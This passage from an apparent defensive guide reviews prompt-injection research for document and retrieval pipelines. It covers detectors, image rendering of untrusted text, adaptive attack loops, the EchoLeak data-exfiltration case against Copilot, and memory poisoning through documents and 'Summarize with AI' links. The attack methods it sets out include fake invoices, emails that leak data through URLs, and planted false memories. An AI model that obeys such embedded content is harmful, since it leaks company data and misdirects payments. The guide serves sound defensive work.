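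Pipelines also split long documents into chunks, partly because many detectors can examine only a limited amount of text at once. One chunk might end with "send the supplier list" and the next begin with "to this address". Each may pass the check by itself, but a model given both will receive the whole instruction. Overlapping the chunks helps. If each chunk has 500 words and starts 400 words after the one before, any passage of up to 100 words appears whole in at least one chunk. An attacker can still spread an instruction over a longer passage, so the final check should examine the chunks together, in the order the model will receive them.

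### Turning extracted text into a picture

Conversion can also help the defender. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Pictionary, a defence that relies on models tending to follow text over pictures. Just before the model reads untrusted text, the software turns that text into an image, in black on a white background, without removing or rewording anything. The user's request and the developer's instructions still reach the model as text. Since software generally can't tell which tool results an attacker has influenced, Pictionary converts all of them.

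The researchers tested ten models from six developers on AgentDojo and on DirectInject, a new benchmark in which a user attaches a document containing an embedded instruction. With seven fixed attacks, rendering the text as an image never raised the attack success rate and usually lowered it. The rate fell from 75.0% to 0.0% for GPT-5.4 mini on DirectInject, and from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo, which is still high.

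Zhang and colleagues then tried to break the defence with their pool of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One program learned short endings to add to an attack, and another wrote and revised complete attacks. The seven human experts could see the model's replies and tool calls after each attempt. In their 144 hours they submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 worked on at least one model. The researchers ran the pool against six models, with the untrusted content as text and as a picture. As before, a case counted as a success for the attacker if any attack worked.

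| Model | Worst-case attack success, text | Worst-case attack success, picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The defence helped most with models that were easy to attack through text, but it hardly helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The test had fewer than 50 banking cases, so the small improvements for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 amount to about one case each. The results for Haiku also depend on an unusual setting, in which the researchers told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. With the default instructions, it often put off unclear payments, and none of the reported attacks succeeded.

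Pictionary also did better than three earlier defences in a smaller comparison on DirectInject. It reduced attack success to 3.6% on each of three models. With DataFilter, the best of the others, attack success was between 12.5% and 32.1%. The comparison used the same three attacks on every defence, so it doesn't show how each would perform against an attacker who had adapted to it.

### What the picture costs

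The main drawback is lower accuracy. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software faults, success fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Haiku 4.5, but stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6. To edit a program, the model has to quote the existing code exactly, so one misread character can make the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted code didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, though it could often try again. On customer-service tasks, which don't need such exact copying, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

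An invoice pipeline needs exact copying. Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately models transcribe words containing digits or parts of email and web addresses. Opus 4.7 got all of them right, but Haiku 4.5 got only 92.7%. Models often made mistakes on long runs of digits, and GPT-5.4 mini dropped a zero from one account number. A company that uses this method should have ordinary software compare the account number in the model's answer with the extracted text, which still has the original characters.

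Long documents cause another problem because Anthropic's API rejected pictures more than 8,000 pixels tall (about 260 lines of text), and shrinking a tall picture can make its text unreadable. In a test with long documents, Haiku completed 90% of tasks with text, 14% with a single tall picture and 99% with several page-sized pictures. In the programming and customer-service tests, pictures also raised model costs by about 26% to 55%.

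The protection may weaken as models change. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions written in pictures, the success rate of attacks through pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers may unintentionally cause the same effect when they train models to operate computers from screenshots.

### Two kinds of picture

Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks that arrive as images, so their results don't cover scanned invoices or screenshots. Rendering the original page removes hidden text, but Pictionary renders whatever text the extractor found, which can include hidden text.

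| On the invoice | Picture of the original page | Picture of the extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| White text: "approve at once" | Disappears | The model sees it in black |
| Account number that differs in the text layer | Model sees the number on the page | Model sees the number in the text layer |
| Visible request for the supplier list | Model sees it in the sender's layout | Model sees it in plain type |

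The sender controls the fonts, colours and layout in a picture of the original page, whereas with Pictionary the company chooses them. A picture's appearance affects how often a model follows the instructions in it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* that the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B followed one kind of instruction over 25 percentage points more often when the type was larger or the picture was sharper. Making an invoice easier to read can therefore make an attack on the model more effective.

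Liu and colleagues inserted instructions into 191 documents and gave six models each document as text and as pictures. Every model was less likely to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format when given pictures. But Qwen still replaced its answer with the attacker's phrase in 77.96% of cases with pictures, compared with 98.73% with text. This attack is a particular concern for field extraction, where the answer may be an account number.

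The protection was also weaker against an attacker who could try several wordings. With one wording, Qwen added the marker 37.37 percentage points less often when given pictures than when given text. With eight wordings, the difference was 3.33 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern for markers and formatting, but GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through pictures. Some models also lost accuracy on questions that required combining two passages. Qwen's score on these fell from 59.22 to 36.71 out of 100, while three of the other models had no loss.

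Liu and colleagues also ran OCR on the pictures and gave Qwen the resulting text. On the 89 documents with results in every form, Qwen followed the instructions 70.96% of the time in the original text, 1.11% in the pictures and 41.80% in the OCR text, even though the OCR text contained reading errors. A pipeline that turns untrusted text into a picture should therefore do so as its last step before the model, because a later OCR step would undo much of the protection.

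## How well detectors find embedded instructions

A final check on the text a model will receive is useful only if it can recognise an embedded instruction. A detector that screens invoices has to accept ordinary requests, such as to pay within 30 days or to put a reference number on the transfer, and still catch a request for the company's supplier list.

### Three detector designs

The design that needs the least compute is a classifier, a small model that developers train on examples of hostile and harmless text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that receive a document's text, without the user's request, and return a score. PromptGuard's score is the probability that the text is hostile. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts any score above 0.5 as an attack, because the scores are usually below 0.2 or above 0.8. The pipeline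 must then act on the score, for example by quarantining the whole document or deleting only the sentences that scored high.

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the document along with a question about it. PromptArmor, for example, prompts the model to check the text for a prompt injection and copy out any it finds. Ordinary software then finds that passage in the document, allowing for small copying errors, and removes it. A judge may recognise an attack unlike any earlier example, but it costs more to run. Because the judge is itself a language model, hostile text may manipulate it too.

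A filter receives both the user's request and the document, and returns the document without the suspect passages. One such filter, DataFilter, is built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its developers started with about 19,000 ordinary requests, each paired with a harmless text. They inserted a request from one pair into the text of another, at the start, at the end or in between, and trained the model to return the original text. They also included unaltered texts to teach the model to leave harmless documents alone.

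DataFilter needs the user's request because many harmless documents contain commands. A filter that deleted every command would remove most of a to-do list, for example. When the user asks to pay an invoice, "quote this number with your payment" is relevant, but an instruction to send the supplier list isn't.

A filter like this reproduces the whole document, which can introduce errors. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes deleted an attack and then invented a continuation of the text. The developers reduced this problem by training the filter on texts that break off abruptly. An invoice pipeline that uses such a filter should compare the account number and the total with the unfiltered text, in case the model has changed a digit.

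| Design | Example | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | PromptGuard, PIGuard | Document text | A score |
| Judge | PromptArmor | Document text and a question about it | Yes or no, and the suspect passage |
| Filter | DataFilter | User's request and document text | The text without suspect passages |

Filters can do very well against fixed attacks, which researchers write once and use unchanged against every defence. In AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the most effective of four fixed attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time with no defence, 35.7% with PromptGuard and 0.0% with DataFilter. None of the four succeeded more than 1.2% of the time against DataFilter.

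In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model, without further training, to clean each tool result before the agent read it. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 57.7% to 0.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 83% to 74%. A classifier reduced attack success to 8.0%, but the agent then completed only 41% of ordinary tasks. The researchers took the 0.0% result as a sign that the test attacks were too weak.

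### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few files are hostile. Let p be the share of files that are hostile, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of p for résumés. Its detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés from a recruitment software company, or about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence screening software.

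On the CrackedPDFs test files, Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector had r = 0.998 and f = 0.040. With p = 0.01, these rates give the figures calculated earlier for 10,000 files, about 100 correct alarms and 400 false ones, so only one alarm in five is correct. At six minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 50 hours to check them all. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, or 11 harmless files flagged in the month.

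The 1% figure is uncertain. The detector first searches for text that is tiny, nearly the colour of the background or otherwise invisible, then uses a language model to judge whether the hidden passage is an attempt at manipulation. From manual checks, the researchers estimated that 86.1% of its alarms were correct. They also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both this detector and a second one had cleared, and found nothing hidden. But because the sample was small, the miss rate could still be nearly 3%. That would add about 1,800 résumés with hidden instructions to the 878 that at least one detector flagged, so the true share could be as high as 4%.

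Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction, only hidden lists of skills, job requirements or invented experience. Some applicants were already doing this in 2019, presumably to fool keyword searches, since companies did not yet commonly use language models to screen résumés. Hidden lists of skills are closer to false statements than to embedded instructions, so a detector of instructions is unlikely to flag them.

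Roughly 140 of the résumés, or 7 in 10,000, contain explicit instructions. A detector that looked only for those, with the CrackedPDFs error rates, would raise about 7 correct alarms and 400 false ones per 10,000 résumés, so about one alarm in 60 would be correct.

### Error rates on real files

Another reason to doubt that the CrackedPDFs error rates apply to real files is that the hostile files in that test contained instructions, while most of the manipulated résumés contained only hidden claims.

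Zhang and colleagues show how much error rates can change. They ran three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 real résumés. In 100 of these, both of the researchers' own detectors had flagged hidden text and a person had confirmed it. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

| Detector | Hostile résumés caught, of 100 | Harmless résumés flagged, of 9,900 |
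|---|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

DataSentinel asks a model deliberately made susceptible to injected instructions to repeat a code, then flags the document if reading it makes the model fail to do so. On long résumés, the model evidently failed almost every time, with or without an injection, so DataSentinel's high recall was no evidence that it could detect injections.

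PromptGuard caught about 25% of the hostile CrackedPDFs files and flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. Both rates were lower on the résumés, at 5% and 0.06%. The low recall isn't surprising, because only about one in ten of the manipulated résumés contained an instruction. The comparison also favours the researchers' own detectors, which were used to help choose the hostile examples. Even so, a company that relied on the CrackedPDFs results would have expected five times as many catches and over 30 times as many false alarms as PromptGuard produced on the résumés.

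A company can reliably measure a detector's false positive rate for its invoice mailbox only by running the detector on several thousand of its own past invoices. Recall is harder to measure because the company may have no known attacks to test with.

### What detectors blocked in a public contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks through a contest with 839 participants. Each participant wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message that its user hadn't requested. Participants knew which defences were running, and after each attempt they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had flagged it and whether the assistant had sent the intended message to the intended address.

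Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions in the contest's main phase succeeded completely. About 24,400 got the assistant to produce exactly the message the attacker wanted, but detectors flagged 21,400 of these (88%), even though some levels had no detector. Many of the flagged attacks would otherwise have worked.

Avoiding detection also seems to have made attacks weaker. The assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of the flagged submissions but only 4% of the unflagged ones. Some unflagged submissions were harmless tests of the defences, so this difference overstates the effect.

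Detection rates varied widely between detectors. The researchers later reran the detectors on every submission that had made the assistant try to send a message. A commercial text classifier from Microsoft caught 67.8% of those from the main phase, and a judge caught 99.4%. In a second phase, a blocklist prevented participants from reusing earlier attacks or close paraphrases. The classifier caught only 48.7% of the successful attacks from that phase, while the judge caught 96.5%.

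But the judge also flagged 5.0% of 1,000 ordinary work emails from the Enron archive. If one email in every hundred were hostile, the judge would raise 99 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 emails, so about one alarm in six would be correct. The classifier flagged none of the Enron emails. A company choosing between the two therefore has to either miss many attacks or review hundreds of harmless messages.

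Detectors also forced attackers to make more attempts. Teams that succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against the classifier and 506 times against the judge, although the numbers varied enormously. A criminal sending invoices wouldn't get the detailed feedback that contestants did, and 500 rejected invoices should alert the company. To notice them, the company would have to count rejections across all senders, since an attacker can use many addresses.

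Combining the defences worked best. At the level where attackers also had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried got past the classifier, 32% the judge and 17% all the defences combined. In the second phase, no team got past the combined defences for that model. The researchers changed several defences between phases, so it is unclear which change helped. With the thresholds and prompts from the contest, the combined detectors flagged 10% of the Enron emails, which the researchers consider too many for real use.

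### Attacks that change after each attempt

*AutoDojo* automates this kind of persistence, so that researchers can test a defence without recruiting hundreds of people. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built it on top of AgentDojo and a second benchmark called AgentDyn. For each thing an attacker might want, it works as follows:

1. The software puts attacks from earlier research into a document and counts how many user requests lead the agent to do what the attacker wants.
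2. A language model reads the ranked attempts and suggests why some worked better than others.
3. The model writes one new version of the attack.
4. The software tests that version on the defended agent and adds the result to the ranking.

The last three steps repeat six times. The attacking model receives only the number of times each version succeeded and no information about which defence is running. An attacker who redirects payments could get the same count by watching a bank account.

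Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on 389 combinations of user request and attacker's goal from AgentDojo, covering banking, workplace chat and travel. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model. "Useful work" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

| Defence | Useful work | Success of fixed attack | Success of revised attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
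| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder not to obey documents | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting (marks where documents begin and end) | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (another classifier) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent (limits actions) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
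| CaMeL (limits actions) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE (limits actions) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the revised attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases, so a test using only the fixed attack would have overstated its protection. PIGuard still almost halved the success rate of revised attacks compared with no defence.

PIGuard also reduced the agent's useful work by about a third, because it deleted harmless sentences that the agent needed. The researchers ran each classifier on one sentence at a time and removed whatever it flagged. A company that quarantined flagged documents instead would lose less text but have more invoices waiting for review.

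Revised attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed one, mostly against weak defences. The researchers required every revised attack to have new wording, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever worked best, so the higher of the two success rates better estimates the danger. More rounds of revision also help the attacker somewhat. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

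Newer models resisted these attacks much better, with or without a detector. All the attack figures in this table are for revised attacks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PIGuard | Useful work, no defence | Useful work, PIGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 5.1% | 77.2% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 47.4% |

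With Haiku 4.5, adding PIGuard prevented about one successful attack per 100 attempts but made the agent fail about 23 more ordinary tasks per 100. PIGuard reduced the useful work done by the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro by 35 percentage points, and revised attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack did with no defence.

Other adaptive tests have found the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences and an undefended model, all on the small open model Qwen3-4B. The average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases, chosen for their vulnerability, which may explain some of the increase. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used stronger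 adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

According to He et al., the problem arises because these detectors judge whether a text resembles known attacks, and the attacker controls the text. An attacker can keep the same goal and change the wording until the detector accepts it. Developers can train the detector on the new wording, but the attacker can then reword the attack again. Detectors can therefore reduce successful attacks, but they can't guarantee that an adaptive attacker will fail.

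### An invoice with no instruction in it

A detector's usefulness also depends on how much of the task the user leaves to the document. Ma and colleagues sorted the user requests into three types. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and every detail, such as the new address for an account. In a task with open details, the user names the action but leaves some values to the document, as in "pay this bill". In a task with an open action, the user leaves the action to the document too, as in "do everything on my to-do list".

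Revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more often when the user left more open:

| Type of task | PIGuard | ProtectAI | DataFilter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully specified | 17.3% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Open details | 31.1% | 18.5% | 38.2% |
| Open action | 54.2% | 45.8% | 54.2% |

The figures for open actions are imprecise because they come from only 24 cases, based on four user requests. AgentDyn showed a similar pattern for programming and shopping tasks but not for everyday tasks, where the agent read much the same material whatever the user had asked.

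An invoice pipeline normally does tasks that the company has only partly specified. The company has decided to pay its bills, but the amount, the due date and perhaps the account number come from each invoice.

In one *AutoDojo* example, much like the running example of the printing firm, the user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. In the fixed attack, the file contains a fake user message instructing the agent to send money elsewhere. PIGuard removes almost all of it, and the attack fails. The revised attack looks like an ordinary bill, with a small fee, a due date, the attacker's account number and a notice that the payment details have changed. It contains no instructions for the agent. PIGuard passes the bill on unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker.

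By the earlier test of supposing that the document is true, this bill contains a false statement and no instruction for PIGuard to detect. A better detector of embedded instructions wouldn't solve the problem, because an honest supplier with a new account could send almost the same bill.

Defences that limit an agent's actions did much better on this kind of attack. With ROPE and CaMeL, no attack on the banking tasks succeeded against any model with published results. Both track where the values in a tool call came from, so they can block a payment whose account number came from an untrusted file, however the attacker words the file. Across all AgentDojo tasks, revised attacks succeeded against CaMeL at most 1.8% of the time on each of the five models.

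Limits on actions can also prevent useful work. GPT-4o-mini completed 26.3% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without it. On AgentDyn's more varied tasks, the two models tested with Progent scored below 7% for useful work, while GPT-4o-mini scored 43.3% with ROPE, close to its 46.7% with no defence. Limits also don't stop every attack. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, revised attacks got past Progent in 5 of the 24 cases with open actions.

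### How well models resist by themselves

Newer models resist attacks better, so a company might wonder whether it still needs a detector. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in student papers and ran about 40,000 grading trials. The instructions had almost no effect on the grades from most of the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when a long instruction appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a longer paper. The much older GPT-4o mini was highly vulnerable.

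Attacks that people wrote for the *LLMail-Inject* contest were more effective than simple hidden instructions. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed these attacks, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. In earlier benchmarks, attacks against GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed the contest attacks 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% for attacks in earlier benchmarks.

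Later models did better, though against different attacks. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the contest's successful methods, without refining them against a target. Ninety (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. All these models now have successors, and the Claude Opus 5 benchmark results mentioned earlier show how much resistance has improved.

The attack success rate measured for a model in one test can't be assumed to hold in another. Revised attacks in *AutoDojo* succeeded against Haiku 4.5 only 1.8% of the time. In the Pictionary tests, which pooled many attacks, the rate for the same model was 97.6% when it was told not to ask for clarification and zero with the default instructions. The attacker's persistence and a single line in the developer's instructions can evidently matter more than the choice of model.

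For an invoice pipeline, a detector is most useful when the model that reads the invoices is small or old. With a strong recent model, too few attacks may succeed to justify a classifier that deletes a lot of harmless text. A classifier with very few false alarms could still be worth running, because it costs little to run and can alert the company to attempted attacks.

### Checking relevance instead of suspicious wording

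Some recent defences compare the document or the agent's next action with the user's request instead of looking for suspicious wording. He et al. trained a model to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two small open models they tested. The method requires training the model, so a company that rents a commercial model normally can't use it. It may also offer little protection against a bill with a false account number, because paying the bill follows from the user's request.

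Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, describe a method that needs no training and no examples of attacks. MINE divides a text into short passages and represents each one, and the user's question, as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then looks for a group of passages that are close to the question and to one another. If s is the similarity between the question and the centre of the group, the relevance score is

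−½ × log(1 − s²).

With natural logarithms, a similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.51 and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.02. MINE subtracts a larger penalty the more the passages in the group differ in meaning. This favours leaving out a passage about an unrelated subject, such as an advertisement in an article about architecture. The model receives only the selected passages, with the most relevant first.

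In one test on short texts, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time without the penalty and 0.5% with it. On questions about longer texts, which averaged about 4,000 words, none of the five fixed attacks succeeded more than 3.31% of the time on any of the three open models. On short harmless texts, Llama 3.1 70B answered 92.2% of questions correctly with MINE and 92.5% without it, so the method removed little that the model needed.

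Phan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew exactly how MINE worked and placed two on-topic passages at opposite ends of the text. Attack success rose to 4.76% on short texts and 23.20% on long ones. No attacks succeeded against a competing detector, INDIRECT-PIA, but the model answered only 6.2% of questions correctly on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, compared with 85.5% and 65.1% with MINE.

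MINE isn't well suited to invoices yet. It splits text at the ends of sentences, and its developers warn that this may not separate an attack from legitimate content in tables. A more basic problem is that MINE would probably keep a line giving a criminal's account number, because an invoice pipeline needs to know which account to pay and that line is one of the most relevant passages on the page.

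## Storing screened documents and retrieving them later

Once a pipeline has stored the printing firm's invoice, other software can read it for purposes that nobody considered during screening. In March, a model with no tools extracts the fields, so an embedded instruction could only corrupt a few of them. In October, an assistant that can search the whole archive and send email may retrieve the same invoice for a manager in another department, and the instruction could then cause the assistant to email company data to an outsider.

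The invoice also looks more trustworthy in the archive than it did in the mailbox, because an email from outside has a visible sender, while a search result from a folder called "Finance" looks like the company's own material.

### How a passage loses its source

Companies usually connect an archive to a language model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. A typical system works like this:

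1. Software splits each document into chunks of a few hundred words.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the chunk's meaning.
3. An index stores the vectors and the chunks.
4. When someone asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the index returns the chunks with the most similar vectors.
5. Software adds those chunks to the model's input.

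A common measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula doesn't take into account who wrote the text, so it scores a stranger's paragraph about printing costs the same way as the finance department's report.

Splitting a document into chunks can separate a passage from its source. For example, a printing firm's invoice may have the firm's name at the top and "our bank details have changed" at the bottom, in a different chunk. If the index stores only text and vectors, the model receives that line with no sign that a supplier wrote it.

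### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot using one retrieved email. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, internal websites and chats. Ravia (2025) describes the attack, which exploited a flaw numbered CVE-2025-32711, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

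The attacker only had to send an employee an email, which Copilot could then search. The employee didn't have to open it or click anything. The email was long and covered several workplace subjects, so its chunks matched many different questions. When the employee later asked Copilot about parental leave, for example, the search could return part of the email alongside internal documents. The email contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information from the rest of its input in a web address on the attacker's server.

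Several checks stood in the way:

| Check | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Classifier for prompt injections | Embedded instructions reaching the model |
| Removal of outside links from answers | An employee clicking a link that carries company data to an outside server |
| Removal of outside images from answers | The browser sending the data by itself when it loads a picture |
| Content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load pictures | Requests to unknown servers |
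| References to sources in answers | An outside email influencing an answer without the employee noticing |

The attack bypassed all of these checks. The classifier examined the email's wording, and most of the others were meant to stop data from leaving. None of them kept a stranger's email out of an input that also contained confidential documents. Ravia considers this mixing the core of the problem and calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

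Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US vulnerability database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of the theft in its own logs.

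Reddy and Gujral recommend sorting sources into trust tiers and answering each question from a single tier. The assistant would use internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user asks for it. They worked from public information and didn't test this on Copilot, but the reasoning is sound, since an email that the search never returns can't influence the answer. However, some answers will leave out useful emails.

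### What assistants remember

Many assistants also keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that carries over between conversations. An attacker who gets a sentence into those notes no longer needs the assistant to retrieve the original document.

Ordinary businesses already try this. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open a visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including one company that sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

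Microsoft counted attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. Screening documents wouldn't have caught these prompts, because they arrive through a link as if the user had typed them. If the printing firm put such a button on its price list, a buyer's assistant might recommend the firm months later, and the buyer would have no reason to connect the recommendation to the button.

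Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how well documents can plant false memories. They made 700 pairs of an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory to plant. In 200 of the pairs, the memory was about an agent's actions, such as where to upload exported files. One model wrote the attack and revised it using another model's comments on its failures, until the same wording worked in many documents.

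The researchers then mixed false memories with harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. The table shows the results for memories about actions, when the new request was on a related subject and the assistant had controlled its own memory during planting.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Memory retrieved later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
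| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Sonnet 4.6 did much better than the others, almost entirely because it rarely stored the memory. This is a good reason to check a note before the assistant saves it. Even Sonnet's 6.5% may understate the risk from a persistent attacker. When the researchers tried 25 previously successful attacks on Claude's public website, 24 worked again.

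With all the stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases on related requests and at most 5% on unrelated ones. The low rate on unrelated requests does little to protect a finance department, because a false memory about paying the printing firm is most likely to be retrieved when someone is about to pay that firm.

Telling the assistant not to form memories from documents helped some models much more than others. With the best version of that instruction, Kimi-K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, but it stored 64.6% after the attack was adapted to the defence. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero.

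These tests may overstate the danger to an assistant with years of notes. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an earlier attack's high success rates came largely from idealised settings. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five memory systems by adding one hostile instruction to one tool result and following agents through later tasks. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction affected 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, less than without that history. But with one system, Memora, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

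### Separate stores and inherited labels

A company can start by keeping documents in separate stores. Quarantined files should stay out of every search index. Cleared files from suppliers should have their own index, separate from the company's internal documents, because a file that passes screening is still untrusted input. The system can then search only the internal index for a question about salaries, so that no supplier's email comes up, and search both indexes for a question about printing costs.

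Each stored item also needs a provenance label. For the printing firm's invoice, the label could record the sender, the arrival date, a hash of the original PDF, the version of each check it passed and the purpose the company cleared it for. Every chunk, summary, translation and extracted field inherits the label, with a link added to the item it came from. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches such a record for an agent's memory, with a digital signature and an expiry date.

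A signature alone isn't enough, because it shows only who wrote an entry. If the company's model summarises a hostile document, the summary carries the company's valid signature. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, demonstrated this with an agent that summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the system trusted the summary and sent the email the attacker wanted. When the summary kept a link to its source, the system blocked the email.

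That test used a scripted agent. In 20 trials with a real model, GPT-5.3-codex, the attack succeeded five times without a defence and never with inherited labels. The sample is too small to rule out a failure rate of up to about 16% for the defence. Verifying and labelling eight retrieved entries took less than a millisecond, so the defence adds little delay.

Labels also have to last as long as the data. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a document on day 1 and uses it in a report on day 4. The tracking software saves its records at the end of the first session and reloads them for the second. Without those records, the report would appear to have no outside source.

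An untrusted document can influence an agent's actions even when none of its text appears in the output. For example, an agent might email a manager only because an invoice contains the word "urgent", without quoting the invoice. *SPA* (2026) covers this case by making any step that depends on untrusted data inherit the data's label.

### Nine trusted documents and one untrusted one

Inheritance gets harder when an item has several sources. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of nine internal finance reports and the printing firm's invoice. Give each trusted document the value 0 and each untrusted one the value 1. The strict rule is

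label of summary = max(label₁, label₂, …, label₁₀) = 1,

so the whole summary is untrusted.

A majority rule would be less strict but unsafe, even when nine-tenths of the material is trusted, because an instruction in the invoice could change any sentence in the summary, including one that appears to come from a finance report. An attacker would only have to wait for someone to summarise the invoice with enough internal documents to form a majority.

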